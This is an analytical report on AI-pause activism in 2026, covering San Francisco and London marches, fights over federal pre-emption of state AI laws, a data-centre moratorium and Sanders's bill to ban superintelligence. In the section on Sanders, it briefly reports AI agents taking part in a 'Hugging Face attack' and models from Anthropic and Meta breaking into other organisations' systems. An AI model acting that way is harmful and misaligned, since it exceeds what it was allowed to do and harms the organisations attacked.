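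Some marchers in July raised similar concerns, complaining about rising rents, job losses and environmental harm. Several told reporters that mass layoffs at technology companies were already affecting San Francisco. One sign read "Stop slop", a reference to the low-quality text and pictures that AI produces in bulk, and another read "It's not too late to regulate". Trazzi led chants of expletives about Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, two of the three men he wanted a promise from.

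The organisers and their supporters had expected a mixed crowd. Before the march, *you should come to the ai protest*, an essay addressed to people in AI safety and at AI companies, warned that they would meet people who cared about water or child abuse images, or who refused to use AI at all. It urged them to come anyway because the march was still about a conditional pause, and if they stayed at home, only people with other concerns would be left. It added that company employees would be supporting a goal their employers had already hinted at.

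The narrow demand brought in at least one person a broader one would have put off. Sloan (2026) says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he wouldn't have joined a march about AI being bad in general. He was impressed that this one had a definite objective the companies could conceivably meet. PauseAI organises around a pause for a similar reason. Da Rui and Fournes say a movement needs one clear, defensible demand, though they expect their supporters to be useful for any serious safety policy.

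Reporters tended to mention the pause but leave out the condition that competitors pause too. The Hindustan Times reported that the marchers wanted regulation and wanted the companies' heads to halt development. The Financial Express stated the demand accurately, but then described the crowd as calling for more regulation and for companies to restrict all new model training. PauseAI might not mind the omission, since an unconditional halt is closer to its own core demand. The omission is worse for Stop the AI Race, because an Anthropic employee who reads the coverage will think the marchers want her company to stop while its competitors carry on.

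The demand itself changed in the autumn.

| Protest in 2026 | What the organisers asked for | Estimates of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Conditional pause by the companies | "dozens" to about 200 |
| 11 July | Conditional pause by the companies | over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency | about two dozen to "dozens" |
| 14 November | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | about 150 |

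Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the September march, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens". The organisers held the march on a Thursday to coincide with a technology conference, so the low turnout doesn't show that the longer list of demands put people off. Some participants again raised data centres' energy use.

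In September, Trazzi said that industry leaders had already asked the US government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them, which may explain why he had turned to governments. If company heads say they would slow down but can't do so alone, another such statement from them won't achieve much.

The easiest way for a group to lose its core demand under a conditional pause is for a company to agree to the pause and carry on as before. Sloan quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, saying it expects the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But under the statement, this depends on systems for checking compliance, which the institute says it will help build. Until those systems exist, Anthropic can support a pause in principle without pausing any of its work.

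The condition is hard to meet because every developer has to stop. Suppose there are six major developers and each has a 90% chance of stopping in a way that the others find credible. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six stop is 0.9^6, or about 53%. With a 70% chance each, it falls to about 12%. In practice the companies would watch one another, so a few early promises could make the rest more likely, and one refusal could make everyone else give up. A promise from Altman or Amodei is therefore useful mainly for persuading a government that could compel the other companies to stop.

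### A law that left and right both opposed

In 2025 Republicans put a clause into President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people noticed the clause until the House of Representatives had passed the bill. Opposition then grew quickly. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how it brought together left-wing senators such as Sanders and Ed Markey, union leaders, strict religious conservatives, and right-wing populists such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene.

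They had very different reasons. Greene, who had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause, called it a violation of states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI and feared Congress would undo it. Her legislature wouldn't meet again for two years, so it couldn't quickly pass a replacement. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors supported Trump's aim of American dominance in AI but wanted to keep their power to protect their citizens.

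Supporters of the clause tried to divide its opponents. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the clause, and the Senate passed their amendment 99 to 1 in July.

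That margin exaggerates how many senators had opposed the clause from the start. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied in Washington, told Woolf that in the early hours everyone realised the clause didn't have enough votes. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so with all the Democrats against them they could lose only three of their own and still win. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth. Once the clause was certain to fail, the other Republicans had little reason to vote for it.

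The opponents of pre-emption had agreed only that the states should keep their powers. Paxton told Woolf that she wanted Texas to go on regulating AI lightly, a much weaker policy than stopping companies from building it. A pause group could work with her against pre-emption, but would probably have lost her support if it had asked for a pause in return. Winning the vote also brought the group no closer to a pause, because the Senate had preserved the states' right to make laws about AI but had not limited the training of any model.

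The White House has kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Colorado had already replaced its main AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought. Preserving states' powers in Congress evidently doesn't guarantee that a state will keep using them.

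Later proposals for a federal law have treated the old opponents differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers. It would also leave local authorities to decide where data centres go, and it promises action on electricity prices. Parents, and residents fighting a data centre, would therefore keep much of what they defended in 2025, while a safety group that wants a state to restrict frontier training would lose the chance to get that restriction.

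The approach had some success with Blackburn, who had been central to defeating the clause in 2025. WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that she called the new framework a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion. It also quotes Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, describing the framework as an attempt to build "a larger tent".

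The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan followed with a draft bill in June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and open their records to independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

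Some safety advocates would consider three years without state AI laws a reasonable trade for the draft's auditing rules, because no state could apply rules that strong to the whole country's industry. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a revolt that included unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

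The successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from creating new duties for developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. It would not affect state laws that protect minors. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override state laws in the past year has been a statute, and that Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

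It is unclear whether the alliance of 2025 still holds, because Congress hasn't tested the whole of it again. The clause in the budget bill needed only a simple majority, so rebel Republicans were essential to defeating it. An ordinary bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can block it without help from Bannon or Blackburn. The right hasn't abandoned the cause, since some of Trump's populist supporters opposed the executive order.

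A coalition against federal pre-emption of state AI laws might break up over a pause. Stopping frontier training would require a national law, backed by a treaty, that overrode any state wanting to host the companies. Governors who opposed pre-emption because they wanted to make their own decisions would object to that law for the same reason. A pause group that joins the fight against pre-emption would be wise to explain that it objects to removing limits on AI, and to avoid promising to defend the states' powers in every case. Otherwise the governors can quote its own arguments against it when it asks Congress for a pause.

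### A halt to data-centre construction

The data-centre bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced on 25 March 2026 would halt construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. People who otherwise have little in common support this demand. A farmer next to a proposed site wants the fields left undeveloped. A union may want Congress to protect jobs before construction resumes. Safety groups could use the moratorium as leverage to get limits on frontier training, and a long moratorium might itself slow training by making computing power scarcer.

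The idea also appeals to some people on the right. Hawley didn't endorse the moratorium, but he told a journalist that its sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders and Bannon have found common cause against data centres. One organiser described the crowd at a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, as ranging from goths to grandmothers with walkers. More than a hundred people spoke, and the meeting went on past two in the morning.

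Supporters agree on the moratorium but not on what should end it. "Comprehensive AI legislation" could mean a law on children's chatbots, electricity bills and retraining that sets no limit on how powerful the next model may be. If Congress passed such a law, builders could return to work and most of the coalition could reasonably celebrate. Safety groups, having helped to win the law, would have to start campaigning again without the moratorium.

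Many local opponents might not wait for Congress. Heatmap found that developers cancelled about 40% of the projects that met local opposition in 2025. The cancelled projects were worth more than $50 billion. Campaigners with a fair chance of winning at the next planning meeting have little reason to work on a federal bill that one expert forecaster gave a "less than zero" chance of passing. Still, legislators in 12 states have proposed temporary bans of their own, which suggests wider ambitions.

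Water is the most awkward subject for a safety group that joins local opponents of data centres. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned it, but many safety advocates think the problem is greatly exaggerated. National comparisons with farms and factories can't settle a local argument, because a data centre that uses a trivial amount of water by national standards could still place a large new demand on a small town's wells. Residents need to know the figures for their own supply.

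A group that considers the water claims false shouldn't repeat them to please its partners. If a reporter finds that the group exaggerated about water, readers may reasonably doubt its claims about extinction, which are much harder to check. The group can talk about electricity instead, because data centres do use a lot of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines and equipment on to all their customers. In Georgia, a promise to cut electricity rates put Democrats on the state's utility commission for the first time in over 20 years.

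Yet complaints about electricity can be resolved without reducing the risk of extinction. In March 2026, AI companies signed voluntary pledges to build their own power plants. If they keep those pledges and bills stop rising, residents who objected to the cost will have what they wanted, but the data centres can still train more powerful models. Similarly, recycling a data centre's water would address complaints about water use without limiting the models trained there.

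Stopping one project can also just move it elsewhere, as happened when the developer left Matthews, North Carolina. A national moratorium would prevent this within the United States, but companies could still build abroad. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it was building a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Companies could also keep training models in the data centres they already have. Understanding AI cites Wired's Paresh Dave, who observed that many factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centres face almost no opposition, which suggests that people mostly object to having a data centre nearby.

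ControlAI's refusal to support a moratorium looks reasonable, since a moratorium could win many votes without reducing the risk the group cares about. Other groups may prefer to support one for leverage and say publicly what they would want in return for lifting it, such as a legal limit on frontier training. If they don't state their terms, the public can't distinguish them from residents who would be satisfied if the building went somewhere else.

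### From a construction ban to a superintelligence ban

Sanders soon went much further, announcing a bill on 3 September 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI development. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the full legislation on 23 September.

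The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Development of advanced AI would stop until the department had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. It could then resume under supervision, but the ban on superintelligence would remain. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

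What a ban on superintelligence would cover depends heavily on how the term is defined. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, which includes AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of Sanders's announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as AGI. Under the lower threshold, companies and regulators could argue over whether a product already on sale was illegal.

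This is far closer to the pause groups' main demands than a halt to construction. The permanent ban is nearly what ControlAI demands, applied first to one country. PauseAI wants a treaty first, whereas Sanders would stop American companies at once and seek agreement with other countries afterwards. Stop the AI Race had asked the companies to pause only if everyone did, so its supporters inside them might find Sanders's version harder to accept, though some have backed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporting statements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

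The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Sanders and Casar introduced it in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Any bill that hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The next House will be friendlier, but many Democrats prefer ordinary regulation, and Trump can still veto whatever passes.

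Sanders explained his change of policy mainly by pointing to recent events. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) describes how he quoted messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face attack. He also cited Amodei's remark that AI systems were "unpredictable and difficult to control", and a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies that development could outrun their ability to understand or control it. His office added that models from Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and that companies had talked of pausing when necessary but taken no meaningful steps towards it.

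Those events can't be the whole explanation. Every member of Congress could read about the Hugging Face attack, and hardly any responded by proposing to ban superintelligence. Sanders was unusually ready to propose a ban. At his press conference in March, he had already said that AI might threaten "our very survival", a view he credited partly to people who knew far more about the subject than he did. Four days before that press conference, marchers in San Francisco were telling one another that they had Bernie on their side. It seems likely that experts had convinced him of the danger by the spring, and that the summer's incidents then persuaded him either that a halt to construction was too weak or that voters would now accept a stronger remedy.

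Electoral politics may have helped too. The midterm elections were two months away when Sanders made his announcement, and possible presidential candidates for 2028 were hurrying to publish AI plans. Maryland's governor Wes Moore announced his plan on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. But Moore proposed regulation, so electoral politics alone doesn't explain why Sanders chose a ban.

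Sanders was worried about human survival before he introduced the data centre moratorium, and the reasons he later gave for a ban were about companies losing control of their models, so none of this shows that working together on data centres persuaded him to support the core ask. An ally may be most likely to adopt a pause group's demand when someone he trusts has explained the danger to him before an incident makes it news. It is much less clear whether the residents and trade unionists who liked his moratorium will also support a ban, since a farmer in Michigan, for example, may welcome a halt to construction without having any opinion about superintelligence.

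## Running a joint protest: the London march of February 2026

Groups that can't agree on one demand can still march together, each making its own. PauseAI UK tried this on Saturday 28 February 2026, when it marched past the London offices of the big AI companies with Pull the Plug and several smaller groups. At least half a dozen people who were there wrote about it, making it the best-documented joint protest about AI. Some were delighted, while one columnist thought it ridiculous.

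### The organisers and their safeguards

Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, names five organisers: PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble, Mad Youth Organise and Blaksox. Only PauseAI UK campaigns mainly about catastrophe. Assemble and Pull the Plug both want citizens' assemblies. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug* (2026), Mad Youth Organise wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and Blaksox works for fairer treatment of Africa and the Global South.

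Pull the Plug was only a few months old. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that people could talk about both what AI does now and less likely but very serious dangers, without treating them as competing concerns.

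Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, expected people in AI safety to be nervous about marching with Pull the Plug. He had noticed that most of them favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings once they meet the partners. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but he still set up three safeguards to keep PauseAI's message focused on the risks of future AI. The two groups would have clearly distinct brands, and PauseAI would have its own sign-up page and demand.

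On that page, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle". Stop the AI Race asks for the same conditional pause, but PauseAI added that independent auditors would check that each company and country was keeping to an international treaty. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as already supporting the pause, which left Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to persuade.

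Pull the Plug invited people to the same place and time for a different purpose. On its own sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, the group asked for citizens' assemblies and did not mention a pause or extinction. Someone could have signed up there and marched without reading PauseAI's demand.

PauseAI seems to have strengthened the separation over time. One copy of its page, with 24 people registered, is titled "March Against the Machines", the name Pull the Plug used, and promises talks by scientists who deeply understand the technology. Another copy, with 92 registered and so probably later, is titled "AI Safety March" and promises speeches by "people" who deeply understand it. The wording about speakers may have changed because PauseAI had trouble finding scientists or because it learned who its partners were inviting.

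### Placards, speeches and chants

The marchers gathered outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and stopped at Meta, Google DeepMind and Google on their way round King's Cross. Phil Hazelden wrote an account of the march, which was his first protest. He thinks superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise rather optimistic about AI. He estimated that about half the placards were in PauseAI's orange and black, a third were Pull the Plug's, and the rest were homemade. Judging by the placards alone, PauseAI would have seemed the senior partner. The organisers gave Hazelden a placard with a message he agreed with, and the choices included "if you can't steer, don't race".

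The speeches covered a wide range of subjects. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear arms. Rachael Kent of King's College London, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about the power of large technology companies. Transformer noted that she hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, talked about electricity. Real Media reported that he compared the 50 gigawatts sought for 140 planned British data centres with the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day that February. One speaker outside Google praised an app that identifies birds by their song.

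Some of these subjects are serious, but the remedies have little to do with a pause. Tougher competition law would address much of what Kent said, and a cleaner grid would address part of what Stoneham said, but AI companies could keep training larger models with both in place.

PauseAI's own speaker, Maxime Fournes, was also tactful about the demand. Outside DeepMind, he told the crowd that the groups disagreed about many things. "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down," he said. This fairly summarized what the groups had in common, but slowing down is a weaker request than a halt, and the summary left out the company heads and the treaty.

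The host had the microphone more often than anyone. At Meta she asked the crowd whether it trusted the technology giants to protect its jobs, its data and its children, and the crowd shouted "no!" each time. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a scornful Spectator column, Evans (2026) describes the host asking whether people could trust "the tech bros" and whether they needed regulation, then teaching them to chant "It's not too late to regulate". Evans was amused to hear opponents of robots repeating a slogan on command. Neither report mentions her explaining a pause in principle, though she could have done so in one sentence at every stop.

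Hazelden happily joined in with "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", which gives the demand and the reason for it in seven words. He was lukewarm about "Pull the plug!" and kept quiet for "Stop the slop!" because low-quality AI content isn't what worries him. Another chant told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. In his account, he responded to it with an expletive.

Some marchers tried to bring extinction back into the march. One near the front started a chant that rhymed "AI" with "die" on the way to the closing assembly. Some others joined in, but not enough for Hazelden to hear it. Evans heard a student start a similar chant after the stop at Meta, and wrote that the marchers took it up enthusiastically. The crowd seems to have been willing to shout about extinction when somebody supplied the words, so PauseAI might have got more such chants by agreeing a few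 with the host beforehand.

PauseAI UK's members argued about the word "techbro" in their group chat for days afterwards. One member thought that those who wanted to drop it had won the argument. PauseAI UK tries to use politically neutral language, and the word was also a poor fit for the day's demand because it insulted the people who would have to make the promise. It could also put off their employees, whose support Michaël Trazzi had found very useful during his hunger strike.

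### The assembly

The march ended at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury, with free hot food and an assembly run by Assemble. People sat in small groups at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. Somebody from each table then summarised its conversation for the room, and one person gave an overall summary. Hazelden's table had six people. If that was typical, about 70 people took part, or roughly a quarter of the crowd at its largest.

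Three people at Hazelden's table worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. The table's summary put extinction first in a long list. Hazelden thought a fair summary would have given extinction as much weight as everything else combined, but he hadn't volunteered to speak and would have felt rude doing it. Someone from another table reported that everyone there wanted to be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary again put extinction first in a long list.

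Summarising a discussion as a list of concerns dilutes the most widely held ones, even if nobody intends it, because each concern gets one line however many people hold it. If half the room fears extinction most and the other half has nine different worries, extinction gets one line in ten. The organisers could have prevented this by asking each table for a show of hands and reading out the numbers.

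Da Rui and Fournes recall that, at the same assembly, people who had attended because of present harms began to support a pause. Both accounts may be accurate, since people at one table could have changed their minds while those at another were discussing WhatsApp.

A marcher who had to leave before the citizens' assembly thought it was misconceived, because such assemblies get their authority from having members who represent the public, and people who have just been on a protest march don't. Another reader replied that an assembly could still be useful, because people who have talked to one another are more likely to come back. According to Real Media, the participants worked on a strategy that Pull the Plug planned to promote over the following months, so PauseAI's supporters were helping to draft another organisation's plans.

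### Was it worth it?

Hazelden concluded that the sensible parts of the day had been lost in what he called "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He guessed that the partners had chosen most of the speakers, perhaps one for each group, and that speakers affect the tone of a march more than the marchers do. If each group had one speaker, PauseAI UK would have given a fifth of the speeches while supplying up to half of the marchers. At least two of its people spoke, so its share may have been slightly larger.

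Hazelden knows Miller and is a friend of Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's deputy director, who saw his account before he published it. He didn't think PauseAI had acted badly and said he might go to another of its protests, but probably not to one it organised with a group he disliked. A group that holds a joint event can evidently lose some of its own supporters while gaining supporters from other groups.

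Several people replied to him. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought his description was about right but said the march was for the public, journalists and politicians rather than for him. Most of that audience, the volunteer said, had hardly thought about superintelligence. The volunteer concluded, "Number went up. Dilution cost was low." The first claim is easy to check, but checking the second would require asking the audience what they heard. Another marcher said the day had exceeded expectations and increased their trust in Miller and da Rui.

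One reply described protest as a left-wing medium, where the most experienced protesters bring their politics with them. It gave the example of a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024, where the most talented speaker by far condemned AI companies over Palestine. If a protest in PauseAI's own name can take on other causes this way, choosing partners carefully won't be enough to prevent it.

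An attendee who thinks warnings about superintelligence are mostly hype complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* of "doomer" rhetoric from speakers and organisers, and called it the worst possible basis for a popular front. The attendee thought PauseAI looked like an equal partner, at least in the presentation. Hazelden, at the same march, heard only a few references to extinction. Each probably noticed what they disliked, so neither is a good guide to how the speeches were divided among topics. Transformer's reporter, who had less of a stake, wrote that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk and other speakers about other things.

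Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by one of the group's media volunteers, is the warmest account, and it shows how an ally can change a demand while supporting it. She wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause, and she sincerely wanted one, but her reason was to let the public decide what AI is for and who controls it. She doesn't mention the risk of AI killing everyone. She also fitted the march to Extinction Rebellion's own three demands: tell the truth, act now and decide together. A reader would learn that people had marched for a pause but would misunderstand what would end it. PauseAI wants the pause to last until AI is proven safe, whereas she wanted it to last until the public had made a decision, which could come sooner and go either way.

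She also described explaining the march to a passer-by who asked what her biggest fears were. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but those seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she began with the energy and water that data centres use. He turned out to be a lawyer who was worried that AI drafted documents better than he did. Even committed marchers tend to start with the concerns that are easiest to explain, and extinction is rarely one of them.

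Miller's safeguards worked for everything PauseAI printed or published. The placards were distinct, PauseAI's sign-up page set out its demand in full, and its press release led with it. The safeguards he had listed did not cover the speeches, the chants or the assembly's summary, where the demand got lost. A group in PauseAI's position could also ask for a fixed share of the speeches and a sentence about its demand in the host's script before agreeing to a joint march.

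### How many came, and for whom

Estimates of the crowd vary enormously.

| Source | Figure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | People at the rally before the march |
| Real Media | "a couple of hundred" | People who visited the company offices |
| Salleh | nearly 300 | People outside OpenAI |
| Transformer | 300 | The crowd at its peak |
| Press release from PauseAI (2026) | more than 300 | Marchers |
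| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| Later notice from PauseAI | around 500 | Marchers |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "thousands" | Marchers |

Most of these figures can be true together. Evans may have counted before the latecomers arrived, and 500 people could have attended over the whole day even if no more than 300 were there at once. PauseAI's later figure looks like Pull the Plug's count for the whole day, mistakenly applied to the march. "Thousands" doesn't fit any of the other figures. Miller considered even 300 very uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd from one place.

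The number of those 300 who came for its own demand matters more to a single-issue group. PauseAI UK said the two main groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 of the marchers were its own. One marcher estimated from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one, which would put PauseAI's share at about 75. About 75 people had also attended PauseAI's previous large London protest, outside Google DeepMind in June 2025.

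| PauseAI's share of 300 | Its marchers | Compared with June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All (if the partner is ignored) | 300 | Four times as many |
| Half | 150 | Twice as many |
| A quarter | 75 | No change |

If the lower estimate is right, PauseAI's own turnout had not grown in eight months, and its partners supplied the entire increase. PauseAI's figure implies that its own turnout had doubled in that time and that the partners then doubled the total.

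The registrations support PauseAI's figure over the lower one. By the day of the march, 227 people had signed up on PauseAI's page. In June, just over 100 had signed up and about 75 came. At the same rate, about 170 of the 227 would have come. If only 75 came, two-thirds of those who registered stayed away. Miller also said that PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug, which is hard to reconcile with Pull the Plug having three times as many marchers. But Pull the Plug's supporters may have been more likely to bring friends who never registered, and the marcher who made the lower estimate said it didn't conflict with what they had seen. There is no exact answer because many people came for both groups, which is also why Miller thought 150 was too low.

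PauseAI UK has said that its protests double in size about every seven months. Growth at that rate from 75 people in June 2025 would give about 165 in February 2026, close to the group's own estimate of the turnout. Miller told a questioner not to take the seven-month figure too seriously, because turnout depends heavily on how hard the organisers work. He blamed a poor turnout in February 2025 on having been busy. The June figure is also uncertain, since Transformer later described that crowd as "a few dozen".

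The same questioner asked where the growth was leading. In one of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios, a million people march on Westminster after an AI disaster, a crowd on the scale of the 2003 march against the Iraq war, and the prime minister opens negotiations for a treaty. Doubling every seven months, the marches would take over seven years to grow from 150 people to a million, so the scenario depends on the disaster. The questioner put the chance of the growth continuing at 50%, of a large enough disaster at 10%, and of the government acting on the protest at 10%, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller replied that the last two chances shouldn't be treated as independent, because a government would be far more likely to act after a disaster, and he put the chance of a disaster at 30%. With that figure, the same 50% for growth, and, say, an even chance of the government acting, the result would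 be 7.5%.

The joint march may still have been worth holding. Reporters saw 300 people, more than PauseAI could have brought by itself on either estimate. By the reach-and-share calculation, the march was worthwhile if enough of the larger audience came away knowing about the pause, but nobody asked them, so it is unknown whether enough did.

### The coverage, and a second march in November

Hazelden had written that his view of the day would depend partly on whether journalists presented it as a march about extinction, which would make him feel better about having gone, or as a march against billionaires, which would make him regret it. His first impressions were mixed. PauseAI UK was pleased to get coverage in MIT Technology Review, the Independent and the Wall Street Journal, although its volunteer thought the war with Iran and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had drawn some attention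 away.

Several smaller outlets got the demand wrong or left it out. Guglielmi's *Londra, in piazza contro l'intelligenza artificiale*, a short item for Italian television, credited the protest to Pause AI but listed the marchers' main concerns as jobs, deepfakes, copyright and data centres' energy use. PauseAI UK believes that having its demand in its name protects it from distortion, but this item gave the name without explaining why the group wants a pause. *London*, an article on the German site rf-news, reported that the marchers wanted to stop the applications of AI, which PauseAI has never asked for, and its headline used the other group's slogan, "Pull the plug!"

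PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's building in Portland Place to Downing Street. Every report that names an organiser names only PauseAI UK, so this march is the closest comparison to one it ran alone. Reports of the turnout differ. Yeni Şafak, using the Turkish news agency Anadolu, and Anews both reported "hundreds". The Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня reported about 1,000, citing a correspondent of the news agency TASS, in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ* (the headline begins "Put AI on pause"). CiudadCCS gave the same figure but used the same quotation from a marcher as the TASS report, so it probably isn't an independent count.

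Miller had hoped for a protest at least twice the size of February's, or about 600 people. The TASS figure is well above that, while "hundreds" could mean more or fewer than 600. If PauseAI really had 150 marchers in February, doubling every seven months would have given it about 360 by late November. That fits "hundreds" but is little more than a third of the TASS figure.

The next table compares what eleven reports and accounts of the two marches told their readers.

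| Report | March | What the marchers wanted | Danger to humanity as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | February | To slow down; a pause (PauseAI); citizens' assemblies (Pull the Plug) | Yes |
| Real Media | February | Regulation, citizens' assemblies | No |
| Guglielmi | February | Stricter rules | No |
| rf-news | February | A stop to applications of AI | No |
| Evans | February | Regulation | Yes, in a chant |
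| Extinction Rebellion UK | February | A pause for public debate | No |
| Anews | November | Regulation; a halt to frontier AI (PauseAI UK) | Yes, on a placard |
| Yeni Şafak | November | A pause and regulation | Yes |
| Sada El-Balad's *البشرية ستنقرض.. مظاهرات في لندن تطالب بوقف تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* | November | A halt and stricter rules | Yes, in the headline |
| Подмосковье сегодня | November | A pause, regulation, a ban on superintelligence | Yes |
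| CiudadCCS | November | A pause and an international treaty | Yes |

All five November reports mention a danger to humanity and a pause or halt. Of the six February reports, only Transformer's mentions both. The three marchers whom Yeni Şafak quotes, aged 24, 33 and 60, all talked about extinction or losing control of AI. In February, Transformer met picture-book illustrators who were angry about copying, a musician who wanted a licensing scheme and a computing graduate who feared extinction.

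PauseAI's message seemed to come through much better when it marched alone, but the news had changed completely between the two marches, and a joint march in November might have got the same headlines. In September, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days, after the stories about rogue AI agents and Jacob Coxon's warning. Miller told him that the first PauseAI UK protest, in 2023, had consisted of two people, and that "suddenly the message clicks". By November, any reporter at an AI march would already have had extinction in mind, and so would many of the marchers.

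The two marches differed in other ways too. The February march went to company offices and the November march to the prime minister's office, where a call for regulation is more natural. Most of the February accounts in the table come from activists, a columnist and small or specialist outlets. The November reports come largely from two news agencies, whose reporters usually ask who organised a march and what it is for. The five November reports are not all independent, because Sada El-Balad translated Anadolu's interviews and CiudadCCS seems to have borrowed from TASS.

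The partners weren't solely responsible for the talk of regulation, either. It appeared in the headline or opening lines of several reports from November, when there were no partners. According to Подмосковье сегодня, one placard said that it was never too late to regulate, almost exactly the chant the host had taught the crowd in February. PauseAI's supporters either picked up the slogan at the march or already liked it.

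With one march of each kind, any of these differences could explain the coverage, and so could luck. Pull the Plug's next march may help a little to separate these explanations. The group called it for 5 December, under the same name as February's march and starting from the BBC building PauseAI UK had used two weeks earlier. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes it as a national demonstration for AI regulation, open to any organisation worried about AI, and contains no demand for a pause. The news will be much the same as it was for PauseAI UK's march. If reporters still write about extinction, the news probably explains most of the change since February. If they write about data centres and copyright, who organises the march matters more.

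That would still not show what happens when the two groups share a platform. PauseAI UK could find out with little effort by having a few volunteers ask passers-by at its next joint march and its next solo one what the marchers want.

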